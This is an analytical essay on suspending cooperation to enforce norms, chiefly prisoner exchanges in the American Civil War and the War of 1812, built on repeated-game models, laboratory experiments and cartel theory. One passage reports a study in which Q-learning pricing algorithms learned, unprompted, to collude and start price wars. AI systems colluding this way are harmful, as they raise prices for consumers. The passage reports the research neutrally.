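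The death tolls count men who died while the exchange was stopped or just restarting, and nobody can say how many would otherwise have lived. The cartel might have broken down anyway over disputes about paroles. Some men would have died of wounds or disease before being exchanged, and others would have returned to their regiments and died in battle. Prisoners also died because their captors housed, fed and treated them badly, which the halt did not require. The halt may have contributed to tens of thousands of deaths if the cartel would otherwise have survived, but the number could be far smaller if the cartel was already about to collapse.

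The estimate also depends on which decision is being judged. Resuming exchanges in late August 1864, when Grant wrote his letter, would have been too late for the 8,000 prisoners already dead at Andersonville, but it might have saved many of those who died at Salisbury that winter. The Confederacy shares responsibility for the length of the halt because it could have tested the Union's promise at any time by offering to exchange every Black soldier it held.

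## What the suspended practice must be worth to each side

In the American Civil War, the halt in prisoner exchanges probably helped Black soldiers who had been free before the war but did little for former slaves. This would make sense if the Confederacy valued the exchanges more than some of its violations but less than others. Game theory can make this comparison exact and apply it to the side that suspends the practice, which also loses something when it stops. We assume for now that each side detects every violation and never sees one that didn't happen, although real armies can't do this.

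### When both sides can break the norm

Suppose two armies hold captives from each other. Either could gain by putting its captives to forced labour, but both would prefer that neither did. Let g be the one-time gain to an army that breaks the norm while the other still keeps it. Let v be how much better off each army is per period when both keep the norm than when both break it. If one army breaks the norm, the other breaks it too from the next period on, so the first army gains g once and loses v in every later period.

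A loss of v next period counts as δv today, the same loss a period later counts as δ²v, and so on. These losses add up to δ/(1 − δ) times v, so the norm holds if

g ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × v.

Now the armies link the norm to a valued practice, exchanging prisoners. The practice is worth w per period to each of them. An army could gain h once by cheating on it, for instance by accepting a boatload of men and sending none back. Under the linked arrangement, a breach of either the norm or the practice ends both. An army that is going to lose both anyway may as well cheat on both, so its temptation is g + h. The norm and the practice both hold if

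g + h ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (v + w).

Suppose δ is 0.8, so δ/(1 − δ) is 4. Let g be 6, v be 1, h be 1 and w be 2.

| | Gain from cheating | Later losses | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm alone | 6 | 4 × 1 = 4 | No |
| Practice alone | 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 | Yes |
| Norm and practice linked | 7 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Yes |

The norm alone falls short by 2, but the practice has a surplus of 7, so in this example the practice could be worth much less and still support the norm. The linked pair breaks even when w is 0.75.

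### Why the practice needs enforcement to spare

Linking lets the armies use incentives that the practice already provides, but it doesn't create new ones. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) established this for firms that compete in several markets and want to keep prices high in all of them. A firm strongly tempted to undercut its rival in one market may hold back if it would lose a profitable arrangement in another. Neubauer (1999) describes this as exporting "slack enforcement power" from one market to the other.

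Linking identical games therefore achieves nothing. If the armies linked two norms like the one above, the gain from cheating would be 12 and the later losses would be 8. Both sides of the inequality double, so the linked norms fail at the same values of δ as each norm alone.

A suspender therefore needs a practice that is valuable to the target but offers little reward for cheating. Two rules about captives that are equally tempting to break won't support each other, however closely related they are. Prisoner exchange is a better candidate, because armies can exchange men in small batches. Each army then risks losing only one batch if the other cheats, which keeps h low, while the exchange as a whole may be worth a great deal.

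Bernheim and Whinston's irrelevance result assumes that losses simply add up. Spagnolo shows in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* that linking markets always helps firms collude if their objectives are strictly concave, meaning each extra unit of profit matters less to them than the last. Losing two markets at once then hurts more than the two separate losses combined. An army that could manage without getting its prisoners back or without imported medicine, but not without both, would be in a similar position.

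### Testing linkage in the laboratory

*Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024) presents the final version of the experiment in which people played two prisoner's dilemmas side by side. Its payoffs make it a close test of the linkage condition. In both games, mutual cooperation earned each player 135 points and mutual defection earned 60, so cooperation was worth 75 a round. Betraying a cooperator earned 216 in the hard game and 144 in the easy one, which was 81 and 9 more than cooperating. With these payoffs, players need a δ of at least 0.52 to sustain cooperation in the hard game alone, 0.11 in the easy game alone, and 0.38 in both games when they link them.

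The main experiment had 436 students in Lausanne. Some played both games with the same partner and could link them, while others had a different partner in each. Every match lasted at least three rounds, after which a computer continued it with a fixed probability δ of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The informative value is 0.5 because δ/(1 − δ) then equals 1, so the hard game alone narrowly fails (81 against 75), but the linked pair holds easily (90 against 150).

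The working paper by Montez and colleagues gives the outcomes at 0.5, as shares of all rounds.

| Mutual cooperation in | Same partner | Different partners |
|---|---|---|
| Both games | 24% | 14% |
| Only the easy game | 17% | 26% |
| Only the hard game | 1% | 7% |
| Neither game | 58% | 53% |

Facing a single partner made both very high and very low cooperation more common but did not measurably change the average. Earlier experiments with simulated markets also gave mixed results. Several found that contact across markets increased collusion, one found no effect, and one found that it reduced cooperation.

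In the second experiment, 128 new students played the hard game first, again at a δ of 0.5. Because a partner could respond to a betrayal within the same round, a δ of only 0.06 should have been enough to sustain cooperation in both games. Players with one partner cooperated in both games in 41 percent of rounds, compared with 23 percent for those with two partners. But players with one partner also more often failed to reach mutual cooperation in either game, at 49 percent compared with 40 percent. Overall cooperation was 60 percent with one partner and 57 percent with two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

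The online appendix to *Multigame Contact* helps explain why the gains disappeared. It covers students who had cooperated successfully in the hard game and had also cooperated in the easy one. When their partner was the same in both games and defected only in the easy one, about half of these students stopped cooperating in the hard game in the next round. Only about a quarter did so when the defector was someone else. Linking thus spread disputes from the easy game to the hard game, where cooperation had been working. In slides on the study, Laferrière and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the idea that linking independent policy issues cannot harm global cooperation.

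The thresholds also predicted the level of cooperation poorly. At a δ of 0.9, players could in theory sustain cooperation in both games with or without linking them, yet in 39 percent of rounds, students with a single partner cooperated in neither game. Even when the linkage condition is met, patient players may never settle on the cooperation they could sustain.

However, the students could not talk to each other, so nobody could state a demand or promise to resume cooperation, both of which are part of reciprocal suspension. Earlier experiments found that communication affects cooperation, so a suspender that explains its terms might do better than these students did, though this experiment does not test that.

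### When only the target gains from breaking the norm

In both the experiment and the example of the two armies, each side could respond to a violation in kind. But often only the target gains from breaking the norm, or the suspender refuses to commit the same wrong. The target then keeps gaining for as long as it violates the norm, because the suspender doesn't cancel the advantage by violating it too.

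Let b be the target's gain in every period in which it violates the norm, and let w again be its value per period from the practice. The suspender stops the practice one period after it sees a violation. A target that always complies gets w in every period, which is worth w/(1 − δ) in total. A target that violates the norm gets w once more before the practice stops, and b in every period, for a total of w + b/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

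w/(1 − δ) ≥ w + b/(1 − δ), which simplifies to b ≤ δw.

The same condition applies to a target that is already under suspension. If it starts to comply, it gives up b now and gets the practice back from the next period, which is worth δw/(1 − δ) today. If it keeps violating the norm, it gets b/(1 − δ). Complying is again worthwhile if b is at most δw. Delay makes the condition stricter, so if the suspender takes three periods to resume, b must be at most δ³w.

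With a δ of 0.8 and a w of 2, the target complies if violating the norm is worth no more than 1.6 per period. A more patient target would give up somewhat more, but never more than 2. If the violation is worth 2.5, the target gains more than it loses in every period of the suspension, and a longer future only adds more such periods. This differs from the norm that both armies could break, where the violator gained once and then lost in every later period, so a patient enough army would always comply.

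The Confederacy's choices broadly fit this condition. It had little to lose by recognising freeborn Black soldiers but much to lose by returning former slaves. If keeping the former slaves was worth more to it than the exchange, another year without exchanges would not have made it return them.

The size of the demand also matters, because the target weighs the practice against everything it would have to give up. Suppose mistreating freeborn captives is worth 0.4 per period to the target, and enslaving the others is worth 2. If its limit is 1.6, the target will refuse to give up both but would give up the first alone. A suspender that demands both may therefore get neither, but if it resumes the practice in return for the first alone, it loses its leverage to win the second. Grant faced roughly this choice in October 1864, when he refused Lee's offer because it left out former slaves.

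The comparison can favour the party that withholds. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes how French forces under Charles de Gaulle occupied part of northern Italy in June 1945 against their allies' wishes. The French meant to annex the area and said they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Harry Truman told de Gaulle that the United States would issue no more supplies to the French army until it left the Aosta Valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and Schelling reports that the message worked.

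France was weighing a small piece of territory against the supply of its whole army, and the Americans could easily see whether French troops had left. The supplies went only one way, so this was not quite a reciprocal suspension, but France's calculation was the same as it would be in one.

### How much the suspender can afford to lose

Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop someone from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make someone act. A deterrent threat that works places little burden on the party making it, because nobody has to carry it out. Compellence often requires a party to start applying pressure before the other side responds and to continue until it does. That party must therefore be able to tolerate the pressure for just as long. Suspending cooperation over an existing violation is compellence, so the suspending side loses the benefits of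 cooperation from the first day.

Let s be the value of the practice to the suspender per period, and n the value it places on the target's keeping the norm. If it gives in, it gets s from now on. If it expects the target to comply after T periods, holding out gets it nothing until then and s + n afterwards. Using its own discount factor, it should hold out if δᵀ(s + n) is at least s. This sets an upper limit on how much it can value the practice:

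s ≤ n × δᵀ/(1 − δᵀ).

When the discount factor δ is 0.8 and compliance will take one period, suspension is worthwhile only if the practice is worth no more than about four times as much to the suspender as the norm. If compliance will take three periods, the practice can be worth only about as much as the norm, and if it will take six, only about a third as much. A government that badly needs the suspended exchange therefore benefits from suspending it only if compliance will come quickly.

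Suspension can work even if the suspender loses more than the target. *Credible commitments*, a text on threats and promises, rejects the common argument that a threat is credible only if it would hurt the opponent more than the threatener. A suspender that loses 3 per period while the target loses only 2 could still prevail if it cared enough about the norm and the target gained little from breaking it.

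### The temptation to resume without compliance

A suspension that hurts both sides gives them a shared reason to drop it. The target can propose resuming the practice now and settling the dispute over the norm later. If the alternative is a long stalemate, both gain by agreeing. A target that expects the suspender to relent therefore has little reason to comply. The Union may have relented in this way in March 1863, when it again allowed exchanges of captured officers although Jefferson Davis had not withdrawn his proclamation.

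Economists study this problem as renegotiation. In the usual theory of repeated games, a punishment must be one that neither player would want to abandon on their own. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, ask whether both would want to abandon it together. They call an arrangement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a situation that is worse for both than another stage of the same arrangement.

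The threat to stop cooperating for good fails this test. In the prisoner's dilemma tabulated earlier, it requires both players to accept a payoff of 1 in every round after a betrayal, when they could agree to resume cooperating and get 4. A plain suspension fails for the same reason. If the practice benefits both sides, both would rather forgive the violation than go even one period without it. But if the target knows that it will always be forgiven without penalty, it can violate the norm again.

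Farrell and Maskin's solution is a punishment that benefits the victim. The offender cooperates while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. In the same game, the victim gets 6 a round during the punishment, so has no reason to end it early. The offender gets 0 but accepts this because it leads back to 4 a round. One round of punishment is enough if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. In a shorter article, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin report van Damme's finding that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be sustained at the same discount factors with renegotiation as without it.

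In a prisoner exchange, the target would have to start keeping the norm and also make a payment, perhaps by first releasing a group of captives and receiving none in return. If those captives were worth at least as much to the suspender as a period of ordinary exchange, the suspender would have no reason to waive the payment. The payment makes compliance less attractive, so the target must value the practice a little more than b/δ. A government at war may also refuse terms that look like an admission of guilt.

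The solution does not carry over to every kind of dispute. Farrell and Maskin describe a variant of stone, paper, scissors in which renegotiation rules out any cooperation beyond what the players would achieve in a single game. In their model of two firms competing on price, a collusive agreement survives only if each firm gets almost a third of the profits, so very lopsided bargains collapse. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general result and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. Economists still disagree about how to define renegotiation-proofness, but the basic worry doesn't depend on the definition: two governments that are both losing from a stoppage can talk to each other, and either can suggest ending it.

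### When the suspender gains from the suspension

If stopping the practice benefits the suspender, the target can easily believe that the suspension will last but has reason to doubt that the practice will resume. Schelling points out that a threat has to offer a choice. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. With deterrence, he can stand still and see that he isn't shot. A target of compellence has to comply first and find out afterwards whether the other side will keep its word or make a second demand. The Confederacy faced this doubt once Grant saw a military advantage in keeping its men prisoner.

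How much assurance the target needs depends on whether it can reverse its compliance. Suppose b is 1, w is 2 and δ is 0.8. If the target gives up the violation for good, complying is worthwhile only if it believes there is at least a 62.5 percent chance that the practice will resume. If it can return to the violation as soon as the suspender breaks its promise, it risks only one period's gain, and a 25 percent chance is enough. For example, an army can improve its captives' rations and cut them again if the exchange does not resume, but it cannot recover captives it has already sent home.

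The suspender can reduce this risk. Schelling notes that when compliance takes time, a compellent threat may require a pledge, a guarantee or a hostage. Releasing prisoners in stages would serve a similar purpose without hostages, because each side would risk only a few men before seeing whether the other had done its part. A record of kept promises also helps, because each one gives the other side more reason to believe the next. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of another of Schelling's books, explains that a successful threat does little to prove that the next one is genuine, because it never has to be carried out.

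A suspender that profits from the stoppage may still keep its promise to resume the practice if it cares enough about the norm. Suppose it gains m per period by withholding the practice, and the target will violate the norm again if the practice does not resume. By the same reasoning that gave b ≤ δw, the suspender does better to resume if m ≤ δn. But the target has to guess how much the suspender values the norm. If the target cannot reverse its compliance, the suspender can keep the practice suspended without losing the concession.

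The suspender is in a much better position if it wants the practice back for its own sake. The practice should therefore be worth more than nothing to the suspender, to give it a reason to resume, but no more than n × δᵀ/(1 − δᵀ), or waiting for compliance would not be worthwhile. For the target, the practice must be worth at least b/δ. If b and n are both 1, δ is 0.8 for both sides and compliance will take three periods, the practice must be worth at least 1.25 per period to the target and between 0 and about 1.05 to the suspender. The suspender's upper limit falls as the expected wait grows, so a target may hold out even when complying would leave it better off, hoping that the suspender will give in first.

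## Suspending cooperation on uncertain evidence

The conditions so far assume perfect evidence, but a real suspender relies on reports. It can miss a violation because no witness was able to report it. It can also react to a false alarm, which is a report of a breach that never happened or that the target did not choose to commit.

Both errors arise over the treatment of prisoners of war. Morrow (2001), in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*, describes how Japan refused to let the Red Cross see American and Commonwealth prisoners in the first months of the Pacific war. The prisoners' governments took months, in some cases years, to find out how Japan was treating them. Few soldiers admit to killing men who tried to surrender, and reports of such killings are often second-hand and usually blame others without naming them.

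False alarms happen because a captor can fall short of the standard while trying to meet it. The war may disrupt its supplies, or a camp commander may ignore his orders. American submarines sank Japanese ships that were carrying American prisoners. A count of prisoners who died in Japanese hands would include those men, although the Japanese did not kill them.

A suspender that makes fewer wrongful suspensions usually misses more violations, and vice versa. If it stops exchanging prisoners at every rumour of a violation, it will often punish a target that has complied, but if it waits for proof, it may never punish a careful violator.

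### Why a cartel punishes when nobody has cheated

Economists encountered this problem in cartels, whose members agree to limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. If the price drops, a rival may have secretly overproduced, or customers may have bought less.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this situation. The firms agree on a trigger price, and when the market price falls below it, they all switch to the output they would produce without a cartel. This price war lasts a fixed number of periods, regardless of the price in the meantime, and then the firms return to the agreed output.

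No firm in the model ever cheats. Each knows the others' costs and can work out that keeping to the agreement is their best choice, so when the price collapses, every firm knows that weak demand is the cause. They still start the price war, because if they overlooked a low price when nobody had cheated, each firm could overproduce in the next period and expect the others to overlook the resulting low price too. No firm gains by sitting out the price war, because once the others have raised their output, its own best choice is to do the same.

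Green and Porter give an example in which firms check the price weekly, demand alone pushes it below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks. This produces about one price war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Such a cartel would spend about a fifth of its time in price wars even if no member ever cheated. Green and Porter showed that price wars can equally be what holds a cartel together, though economists had usually taken them as evidence that it kept collapsing. By the same reasoning, an exchange of prisoners that stops and restarts from time to time has not necessarily failed.

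The result doesn't depend on firms reasoning like game theorists. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, tested Q-learning algorithms, simple programs that learn by trial and error, in a market adapted from Green and Porter's. The programs learned to collude without instructions or communication, and they started price wars after drops in demand as well as after cheating.

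Rival governments are in a worse position than these firms. Firms in the model understand one another's motives, whereas a government at war has to infer from the enemy's conduct whether it intends to keep its promises at all. A false alarm may therefore convince a government that its enemy will never comply. The firms also all see the same price, but a government may not know which report led its enemy to suspend cooperation. If it has been complying, it may conclude that the enemy was looking for an excuse to stop.

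### How weak evidence changes the target's choice

The model below adds uncertain evidence to the case of the one-sided norm, where only the target gains from a violation. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real conflict.

As before, the target gets w per period from the practice and b per period from breaking the norm. Each period, the suspender receives an alarm with probability p (the detection rate) if the target breaks the norm and with probability q (the false-alarm rate) if the target complies. After the first alarm, the suspender stops the practice for good. The target then has nothing more to lose, so it breaks the norm in every later period.

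Let L be how much worse off a complying target is once the practice has stopped. Breaking the norm for one period gains it b now and raises the chance of an alarm from q to p. The loss would begin next period, so compliance pays if

b ≤ δ(p − q)L.

To find L, compare the target's position before and after the stoppage. While the practice runs, a complying target gets w per period, and afterwards it gets b, a difference of w − b. The practice survives into the next period with probability 1 − q, and then the target still has L to lose. So

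L = w − b + δ(1 − q)L, which gives L = (w − b)/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

Putting this into the first condition and collecting the terms in b gives

b/w ≤ δ(p − q)/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the largest violation the target will give up, as a fraction of the practice's value to the target. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the limits are:

| Detection rate p | False-alarm rate q | Limit on b/w |
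|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

With perfect evidence, the earlier condition b ≤ δw applies, so the target will give up a violation worth up to 90 percent as much as the practice.

When the suspender has only a 20 percent chance of noticing a violation in any period, the threat of suspension still deters violations worth up to 64 percent of the practice. The limit stays this high because a target that keeps violating the norm takes the same risk every period and will, on average, set off the first alarm in the fifth. At a detection rate of 5 percent, the first alarm comes on average in the twentieth period, and a loss that distant deters only violations worth up to 31 percent of the practice.

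In the last row, the suspender detects violations as often as in the second, but it also has a 5 percent chance each period of wrongly suspecting a compliant target. Even a target that always complies can expect to lose the practice after twenty periods on average. Compliance therefore benefits the target less, and the limit falls from 64 to 48 percent. If the suspender were as likely to suspect a compliant target as a violating one, the limit would be zero, because complying would not reduce the risk of suspension.

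### How long a suspension should last

A permanent stoppage deters most, but with any false alarms at all it is certain to end the practice eventually, even if the target never breaks the norm. The suspender can avoid this by stopping for a fixed number of periods, T, and then resuming. If the target breaks the norm during the stoppage, as before, the limit becomes

b/w ≤ δ(p − q)k/(1 − δ + δpk), where k = 1 − δᵀ.

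The length of the suspension has these effects when δ is still 0.9, the detection rate is 0.2 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05.

| Length of suspension | Limit on b/w | Share of time the practice runs if the target complies whenever it is running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.11 | 95% |
| 5 periods | 0.32 | 80% |
| 10 periods | 0.40 | 67% |
| Permanent | 0.48 | Eventually none |

A five-period suspension can deter only violations worth up to about a third as much as the practice, compared with about half for a permanent one. But a target that keeps the norm whenever the practice is running still enjoys the practice in twenty of every twenty-five periods. The suspender should therefore choose the shortest suspension that outweighs the target's temptation. This requires a good estimate of b, which the target has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

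A fixed-term suspension differs from reciprocal suspension as defined earlier because cooperation resumes whether or not the target has complied. In this model, the target breaks the norm throughout the five periods and loses nothing more by doing so. If cooperation resumed only once the target complied, the target would have a reason to stop sooner, but the suspender would have to recognise compliance from the same poor evidence.

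### Ignoring small breaches

If each side responds to every apparent breach in kind, one mistake can start a feud. For example, a guard beats a prisoner against orders, the other side cuts its captives' rations, and the first side retaliates. Drawing on work by George Downs and David Rocke, Morrow argues that the sides should ignore small violations and respond only to large ones. They need a common standard, agreed before the war, so that each can predict what the other will tolerate.

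The same idea applies to evidence as well as breaches. Suppose a suspender waits for two independent sources to report a violation in the same period instead of acting on a single report. If each source has a detection rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the combined rates are 0.04 and 0.0025. Under permanent suspension, the limit falls from 0.48 to 0.25, but a false alarm ends the practice after an average of 400 periods instead of 20.

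The result is different when sources are good. If each source detects 80 percent of violations, requiring two reports raises the limit only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.85, and makes false alarms twenty times rarer. A demanding standard of proof therefore has little downside when evidence is plentiful, but when evidence is scarce, it protects the practice largely by letting the target get away with more.

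A threshold also lets the target work out how badly it can violate the norm without losing cooperation. If the suspender acts only when prisoners are starving, a captor can keep them just short of starvation.

Morrow also expects punishment to be irregular and out of proportion to the breach that sets it off, because a side that overlooks many breaches must respond more harshly to the few it punishes. Otherwise, its threat would deter less than a prompt response to every breach. If it responds to only one breach in four, for example, each response must do the violator about four times as much harm to deter equally well.

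He finds the irregularity in the record of twentieth-century wars, in which many violations went unpunished. He is less sure about the disproportion, because it is hard to measure. For example, he asks whether atrocities by US Marines in the Pacific were a disproportionate response to the Bataan Death March, in which Japanese troops brutally marched captured American and Filipino soldiers to prison camps.

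The law of countermeasures requires a response commensurate with the injury, but if Morrow is right, a response that matched only the breach it answered would be too weak to deter. A suspender can also prolong a stoppage, but it can't take away more than the practice is worth to the target. If the suspender overlooks too many breaches, even the threat of a permanent stoppage may not be enough to deter the target.

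### Inspectors and self-policing

Better evidence avoids some of these trade-offs. If inspectors raised the detection rate from 0.2 to 0.5 and cut the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.01, the limit under permanent suspension would rise from 0.48 to 0.80.

Under the Geneva Conventions, outsiders monitor the treatment of prisoners of war. Each warring state can have a protecting power, a neutral country that represents it on enemy territory. Its representatives list the prisoners, carry their mail and check conditions in the camps. The Red Cross also does much of this work, particularly when a state has trouble finding a protecting power. Both sides have more reason to believe a neutral visitor than an enemy official or an angry former prisoner.

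Neutral inspectors can work only where the captor admits them, as Japan's refusal showed. But even if the suspending side cannot tell how the target treats its captives, it can easily tell whether inspectors got in, and it can make access part of its demand. Inspectors are little help on the battlefield, where, as Morrow says, there is too much to observe and the observers would be in danger. Soldiers are most likely to be killed as prisoners between trying to surrender and reaching a holding area in the rear.

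For that stage, Morrow looks to self-policing, in which each army punishes its own offenders. An army usually knows better than its enemy which of its men committed an offence, and it can punish those men, whereas enemy troops who retaliate are likely to hit someone else. Self-policing also keeps the offence from growing into a feud between the armies, and it suggests that the government did not order the offence.

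An army may decide that catching soldiers who break the rules isn't worth the effort. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009), a mathematical companion to a chapter on the laws of war, models a government that chooses how likely it is to catch them. Monitoring is costly, and every soldier the government arrests is one fewer to fight. In the model, the government monitors enough to deter every violation if monitoring costs less than average, and doesn't monitor at all if it costs more.

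Self-policing also does nothing about violations that the government wants. The Confederacy could have disciplined every guard who disobeyed orders and still returned captured soldiers to slavery, because that was its policy. In such a case, the side suspending cooperation needs evidence about the orders as well as the men who carry them out.

### When one false alarm stops two things

In the last section, two parties linked a norm to a valued practice and used the practice's spare incentives to support the norm. When evidence is uncertain, this link also means that any mistake about whether someone broke the norm can disrupt the practice. If the parties kept the norm and the practice separate, a false report of mistreatment would not stop the exchange.

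*Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas 1998) gives an example with two markets. In each, there is a one in four chance that a fall in demand looks like cheating and ends cooperation. The table shows how often cooperation survives when firms treat the markets separately and when apparent cheating in either market ends cooperation in both.

| | Survives in both | Survives in one | Survives in neither |
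|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 |
| Linked | 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 |

Linking removes the middle outcome without making full cooperation more likely. Thomas admits that these strategies are too simple, and the example leaves out the benefit of linking, which is deterring real cheating. He also uses a fuller model to consider a pair of markets, one in which firms observe everything and one in which they face uncertainty. If the uncertain market can support some collusion on its own, linking the two adds nothing to profits. If it can't, linking may make collusion there possible, but when false alarms are frequent, the damage to the fully observed market can exceed the gain.

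In reciprocal suspension, the treatment norm is usually the poorly observed matter and would not hold without outside pressure. Thomas and Willig (2006), in *The risk of contagion from multimarket contact*, call the spread of mistaken punishment "contagion". Montez and colleagues note that when one game is very poorly observed, players who have a choice may want to keep the games separate.

Whether the objection holds in a given case depends on how much the suspender values the norm relative to the practice. In the five-period example above, the suspender and a compliant target have the practice four-fifths of the time, and the target keeps the norm only during that time. Without the link, they would always have the practice, but the target would never keep the norm. Averaged over a long period, linking is worthwhile for the suspender only if the norm is worth at least a quarter as much to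 it as the practice. If the practice saves thousands of lives and the norm concerns, say, the privileges of captured officers, the suspender should not link them.

Matsushima (1998), in *Multimarket Contact, Imperfect Monitoring, and Implicit Collusion*, reached a more hopeful result for firms that meet in many markets. In a single market, firms that can't observe one another properly always lose some of the possible gains from cooperation. If they meet in enough markets, they can capture nearly all of those gains, and they need only slightly more patience than firms with perfect information would.

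A rough calculation shows how combining reports from many camps could help. Suppose an army runs a hundred camps, and in each period the enemy receives a bad report from a camp with probability 0.2 if the army mistreats prisoners there and 0.05 if it does not. One report proves little, but across all the camps the enemy should expect about twenty reports if mistreatment is general and about five if there is none. If it suspends the exchange only after twelve or more reports, it will detect general mistreatment about 99 percent of the time and wrongly accuse a compliant army less than 1 percent of the time. The limit on b/w would then be 0.89, almost as high as with perfect evidence.

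The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If one newspaper story produces all twelve reports, the enemy learns no more from them than from one. An army could also mistreat prisoners in only a few camps, where the extra reports would be hard to distinguish from the false ones. Thomas finds a similar weakness when firms link two markets and there is little uncertainty in each. A firm can cheat in one, count on nothing going wrong in the other, and blame its rival's losses on bad luck.

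Thomas and Matsushima therefore describe different situations. Linking one badly observed norm to one valuable practice risks contagion, while pooling evidence from many places before deciding whether to suspend the practice reduces that risk. A suspender may have one exchange but many camps, in which case it faces the risk but can partly reduce it by pooling evidence across the camps.

### Forgiveness in the laboratory

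Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people respond to apparent betrayal when mistakes are common. They had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each match had a one in eight chance of ending after each round. In the main version, each move also had a one in eight chance of being reversed by the computer. Players learned what their partner had done but not whether it was intended.

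A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version. Rational players could not have sustained cooperation when the partner gained only 3, and participants in that version cooperated 32 percent of the time. In the other versions, where rational players could have sustained it, participants cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time.

In those versions, players were slow to retaliate. After a partner's first defection, they cooperated in the next round 63 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. They were also somewhat more willing to resume cooperation after it had broken down, doing so in 18 to 33 percent of rounds, compared with 6 to 28 percent in the games without errors. Many waited for two defections in a row before defecting themselves. The strategies that earned the most points did not punish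 the first defection, and many of them returned to cooperation after a punishment.

Occasional errors did not measurably reduce cooperation. In the version with the highest reward for cooperation, players cooperated 78 percent of the time when there were no errors and 82 percent when one move in sixteen went wrong. When the error rate rose to one in eight, cooperation fell to 59 percent. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

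Some players reported taking advantage of this patience by cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would blame the computer. A government runs the same risk, with higher stakes, when it gives its enemy the benefit of the doubt.

The experiment fits some wartime problems better than others. Its players always knew that a defection had occurred and were unsure only whether it was deliberate. A government is in the same position when it learns that a guard beat a prisoner but doesn't know whether the guard had orders. The experiment is a worse fit when a government hears nothing from a camp and doesn't know whether any offence has occurred. Waiting for a second offence before suspending cooperation is reasonable when the first was visible, but a government that rarely detects offences may wait a very long time before it sees another.

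### How suspension can cut off the evidence

All the calculations above keep the detection rate fixed, but suspending cooperation can lower it. When prisoner exchanges stopped during the American Civil War, fewer prisoners returned to report on the camps.

This makes it harder to decide when to resume. Suppose the suspender will restart the exchange after five periods without an alarm. At a detection rate of 0.2 per period, a target that was still breaking the norm would go undetected for all five about 33 percent of the time. If the loss of returning prisoners reduced the rate to 0.05, the figure would be about 77 percent. Five periods without an alarm would then be poor evidence of compliance, and the suspender would have to resume on trust or keep the exchange closed.

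Suspending a prisoner exchange does less damage if information can still arrive through mail, visits by neutral inspectors or a continuing exchange of the sick and wounded. A party that plans to suspend cooperation should therefore first find out how much of its evidence comes through that cooperation, and secure another source if it can. Otherwise, even a target that decides to comply will struggle to prove it, because the prisoners who could confirm the change are still in its camps.

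## Prisoner disputes in other wars

During the American Civil War, the Union halted prisoner exchanges and threatened to retaliate against Confederate prisoners, so it is hard to tell which measure changed Confederate behaviour. Other wars offer some comparisons but few true suspensions of exchanges. When governments quarrelled over the treatment of captives, they usually retaliated against the prisoners they held and continued any exchanges. Retaliation could stop an abuse that was easy to see and that the captor could end at little loss. In the Russia-Ukraine war, exchanges have continued alongside widespread torture of prisoners.

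### The War of 1812: hostages for hostages

Britain and the United States went to war in 1812 with different ideas of citizenship. Under British law, a man born a British subject remained one for life, so an Irishman who emigrated and joined the US Army committed treason if he fought British troops. On 13 October 1812 the British defeated an American force at Queenston in Upper Canada and took about 1,000 prisoners. According to The Wild Geese's *Winfield Scott*, an article about an American officer captured there, British officers separated out the Irish-born soldiers on a prison ship at Quebec. They sent 23 men to England to stand trial.

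The American government confined 23 British soldiers as hostages for them. Sir George Prevost, who commanded the British forces in Canada, then confined 46 American officers and sergeants, and the Americans confined 46 British officers. By February 1814 the American agent for prisoners in London, Reuben Beasley, had heard that the British were holding 64 more American officers at Halifax in return. Sean Munger, in a podcast on the affair, says the two sides eventually held hundreds of hostages.

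In April 1814 the secretary of state, James Monroe, admitted that his department had no evidence of whether the 23 men the Americans were trying to protect were naturalised citizens or had been born American. His report appears in the U.S. Senate's *Message from the President of the United States*, along with a summary of similar disputes written by John Mason, who was in charge of prisoners.

One of these disputes came close to a suspension. The British singled out six men from the captured American ship Nautilus. In response, an American commodore boarded a vessel leaving Boston with British prisoners for exchange and took off twelve seamen. When the British returned five of the six to ordinary prisoner status, the United States released ten of the twelve. It kept the other two because Britain had not accounted for the sixth man.

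Mason's summary describes several more releases of this kind. The Americans freed twelve British seamen after learning that Britain had given up six privateersmen it had threatened to try in Jamaica. When the British at Halifax moved ten American sailors from dungeons to airier rooms, the Americans improved conditions for their own hostages step by step. They also released two British seamen after the American for whom they were hostages escaped from Bermuda. Because each hostage was tied to particular prisoners, either side could make a small concession and see whether the other matched it.

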